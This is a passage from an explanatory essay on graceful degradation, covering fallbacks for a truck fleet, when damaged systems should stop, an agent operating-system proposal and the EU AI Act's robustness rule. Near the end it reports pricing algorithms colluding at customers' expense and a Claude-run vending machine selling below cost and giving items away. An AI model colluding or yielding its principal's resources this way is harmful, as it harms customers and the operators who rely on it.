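The owner of design P can also give each truck a default behaviour, like the lift's. Suppose the trucks drive fixed rounds and make 7 deliveries each whenever they receive no messages from the dispatcher. The nine remaining trucks then make 63 deliveries when the dispatcher's truck breaks down. P's average rises to 100 − 12.7q, which is higher than Q's for every value of q, and P no longer misses the minimum of 60. Q is still better only in the worst case, with 81 deliveries against 63. A good fallback can therefore guarantee a minimum while giving up fewer deliveries on average than a different design for normal days, as long as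 the trucks reliably detect that the dispatcher has stopped sending messages.

### When a damaged system should stop

These comparisons assume that every delivery does some good. But partial operation can be worse than stopping when the damaged function keeps people safe. For example, other drivers cannot be expected to tolerate a truck that needs 60 metres to brake instead of 40. Chu and colleagues advise against using their method for safety-critical requirements, such as those of a collision-avoidance system, because these are usually not negotiable.

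In Shelton and Koopman's model, a lift has no utility once it has lost its emergency brake, even if the motor could still carry passengers. But zero is the lowest score on their scale, so this lift scores the same as one whose components have all failed. A lift that runs without a brake should score lower than one that stands still. If utility can be negative, White's preference for sub-optimal performance over none no longer holds in general, because sub-optimal performance can then be worse than none.

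Stopping is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. *Fail-Operational Automotive Software Design Using Agent-Based Graceful Degradation* (2020) points out that in many autonomous driving applications, switching off does not lead to a safe state. A car whose steering software shuts down on a motorway is in more danger than before, and there may be no driver to take over. The paper proposes a form of graceful degradation in which, when one of the car's control computers fails, software agents take computing resources from non-critical applications and give them to safety-critical ones. This significantly increased the number of computer failures the car could tolerate before a safety-critical application failed, without extra hardware. Such a car should presumably keep running in a degraded mode until it reaches the roadside, and then stop.

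A reduced service can also do harm when its users do not know that it is reduced. Suppose the hospital needs 60 units today and can get any shortfall from a second supplier if it calls by noon. If the fleet announces that it has stopped, the hospital calls and receives all 60 units. If the fleet delivers only 30 units without warning, the hospital finds out in the evening, too late to order the other 30. If the fleet had warned it in the morning, the hospital would have got those 30 from the second supplier. The fleet can therefore prevent the harm by announcing the reduction, and does not have to stop.

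AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, similarly advises developers of AI agents to provide a separate fallback for each kind of failure. For instance, a single agent can take over with reduced capability when coordination between several agents fails. Each fallback should notify users that the quality of the answer is lower.

A system can give such a warning only if it detects that something is wrong. Shelton and Koopman assume that a failed component stops producing output, and they exclude components that produce wrong output in the right format. Teams of language models often produce such output, as the silent failures recorded by Zhou and colleagues show.

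**Damage that builds up.** White warns that the lasting damage from a failure can extend to the loss of equipment or human life. A system that keeps working in a damaged state may be risking exactly this. Suppose a truck in design Q is overheating and the mechanic cannot come for several days. Parking it costs 9 deliveries a day. Driving it slowly costs only 3, but the engine may seize, which would put the truck out of service for an extra ten days and cost 90 more. If p is the chance that it seizes on a given day, driving is better when:

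3 + 90p < 9, so p < 1/15, or about 7 per cent

If the risk is 3 per cent on the first day and rises by 3 points with each day of driving, the truck should drive for two days and then park.

An agent with reduced performance can also hold back the rest of its team. If the slow truck makes 6 deliveries but delays four trucks behind it on a mountain road, so that each makes 2 fewer, the fleet loses 8 deliveries to gain 6 and would do better if the slow truck pulled over. Partial performance can therefore be better than none for the fleet as a whole even when an individual truck should stop.

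### Choosing between carrying on and stopping

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design that would make this choice while a system of AI agents is running. One part decides what should happen and under whose authority, and another coordinates the work.

When a job comes in, the software first rejects any agent or tool that would violate a hard constraint, such as the limits of its authority or a rule about where data must stay. It then ranks the remaining candidates by qualities such as reliability, speed and cost. This order supports graceful degradation by preventing the system from violating a hard constraint to get better performance when its usual agent is unavailable. The minimal requirement in the method of Chu and colleagues has the same purpose.

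The system then uses its confidence in the work to choose one of six actions: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, fall back on an alternative, escalate or terminate. This confidence can be based on how clear the request was, how recent the data are and whether the results passed a check. Sharma and Shah do not rely only on the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer. For the trucks, the system might proceed but warn the hospital that its load will be late, or it might fall back on the fixed rounds.

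They also argue against relying on a filter that checks the final output, because an agent may already have changed something in the outside world by then. Terminating an agent partway through a job can be unsafe for the same reason. If the dispatcher program stops after cancelling the old routes but before assigning new ones, the fleet is worse off than if the program had never started. AWS's guidance therefore includes compensating transactions, which undo the completed steps of an unfinished job.

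The proposal is a draft without experiments, and it leaves the rules for calculating confidence to a later document. Those rules are the hard part, because the agents would stop over minor problems if the threshold were too high and keep doing damage if it were too low.

### The EU's rule on robustness

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise in the system or its environment, particularly from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this robustness through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans".

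These plans are optional, and Article 15 does not settle whether a damaged system should continue operating or stop. A provider could plausibly cite either a backup that keeps a service running or a switch that turns it off.

A system counts as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. An ordinary dispatcher for delivery trucks may therefore fall outside the rule. Draft guidelines from the European Commission in May 2026 would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

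Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider robustness the most suitable of Article 15's standards for agents. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, which many of an agent's tasks lack. They also think the robustness rule could extend to failures that arise between several agents. But they criticise the Act for implementing robustness too narrowly, mainly as resilience to technical faults. Backups, confidence thresholds and shutdown mechanisms do little about an agent whose objectives change or that pursues its goal in an unintended way.

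One of their examples comes from German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. This didn't require any component to fail, so there was nothing for a backup to replace.

Their other main example is a vending machine run by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In the first trial, at Anthropic's office, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Claude was still finding products and managing stock, so a monitor that checked only for crashes would have detected no problem, and a backup copy of the same model would probably have made similar mistakes. A limit on losses could have stopped it if someone had thought to set one.

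Gardhouse and colleagues see a partial remedy in Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and so could cover failures that appear only after release. But the article applies only to risks a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which in their view arguably leaves out harm from behaviour the provider did not foresee.
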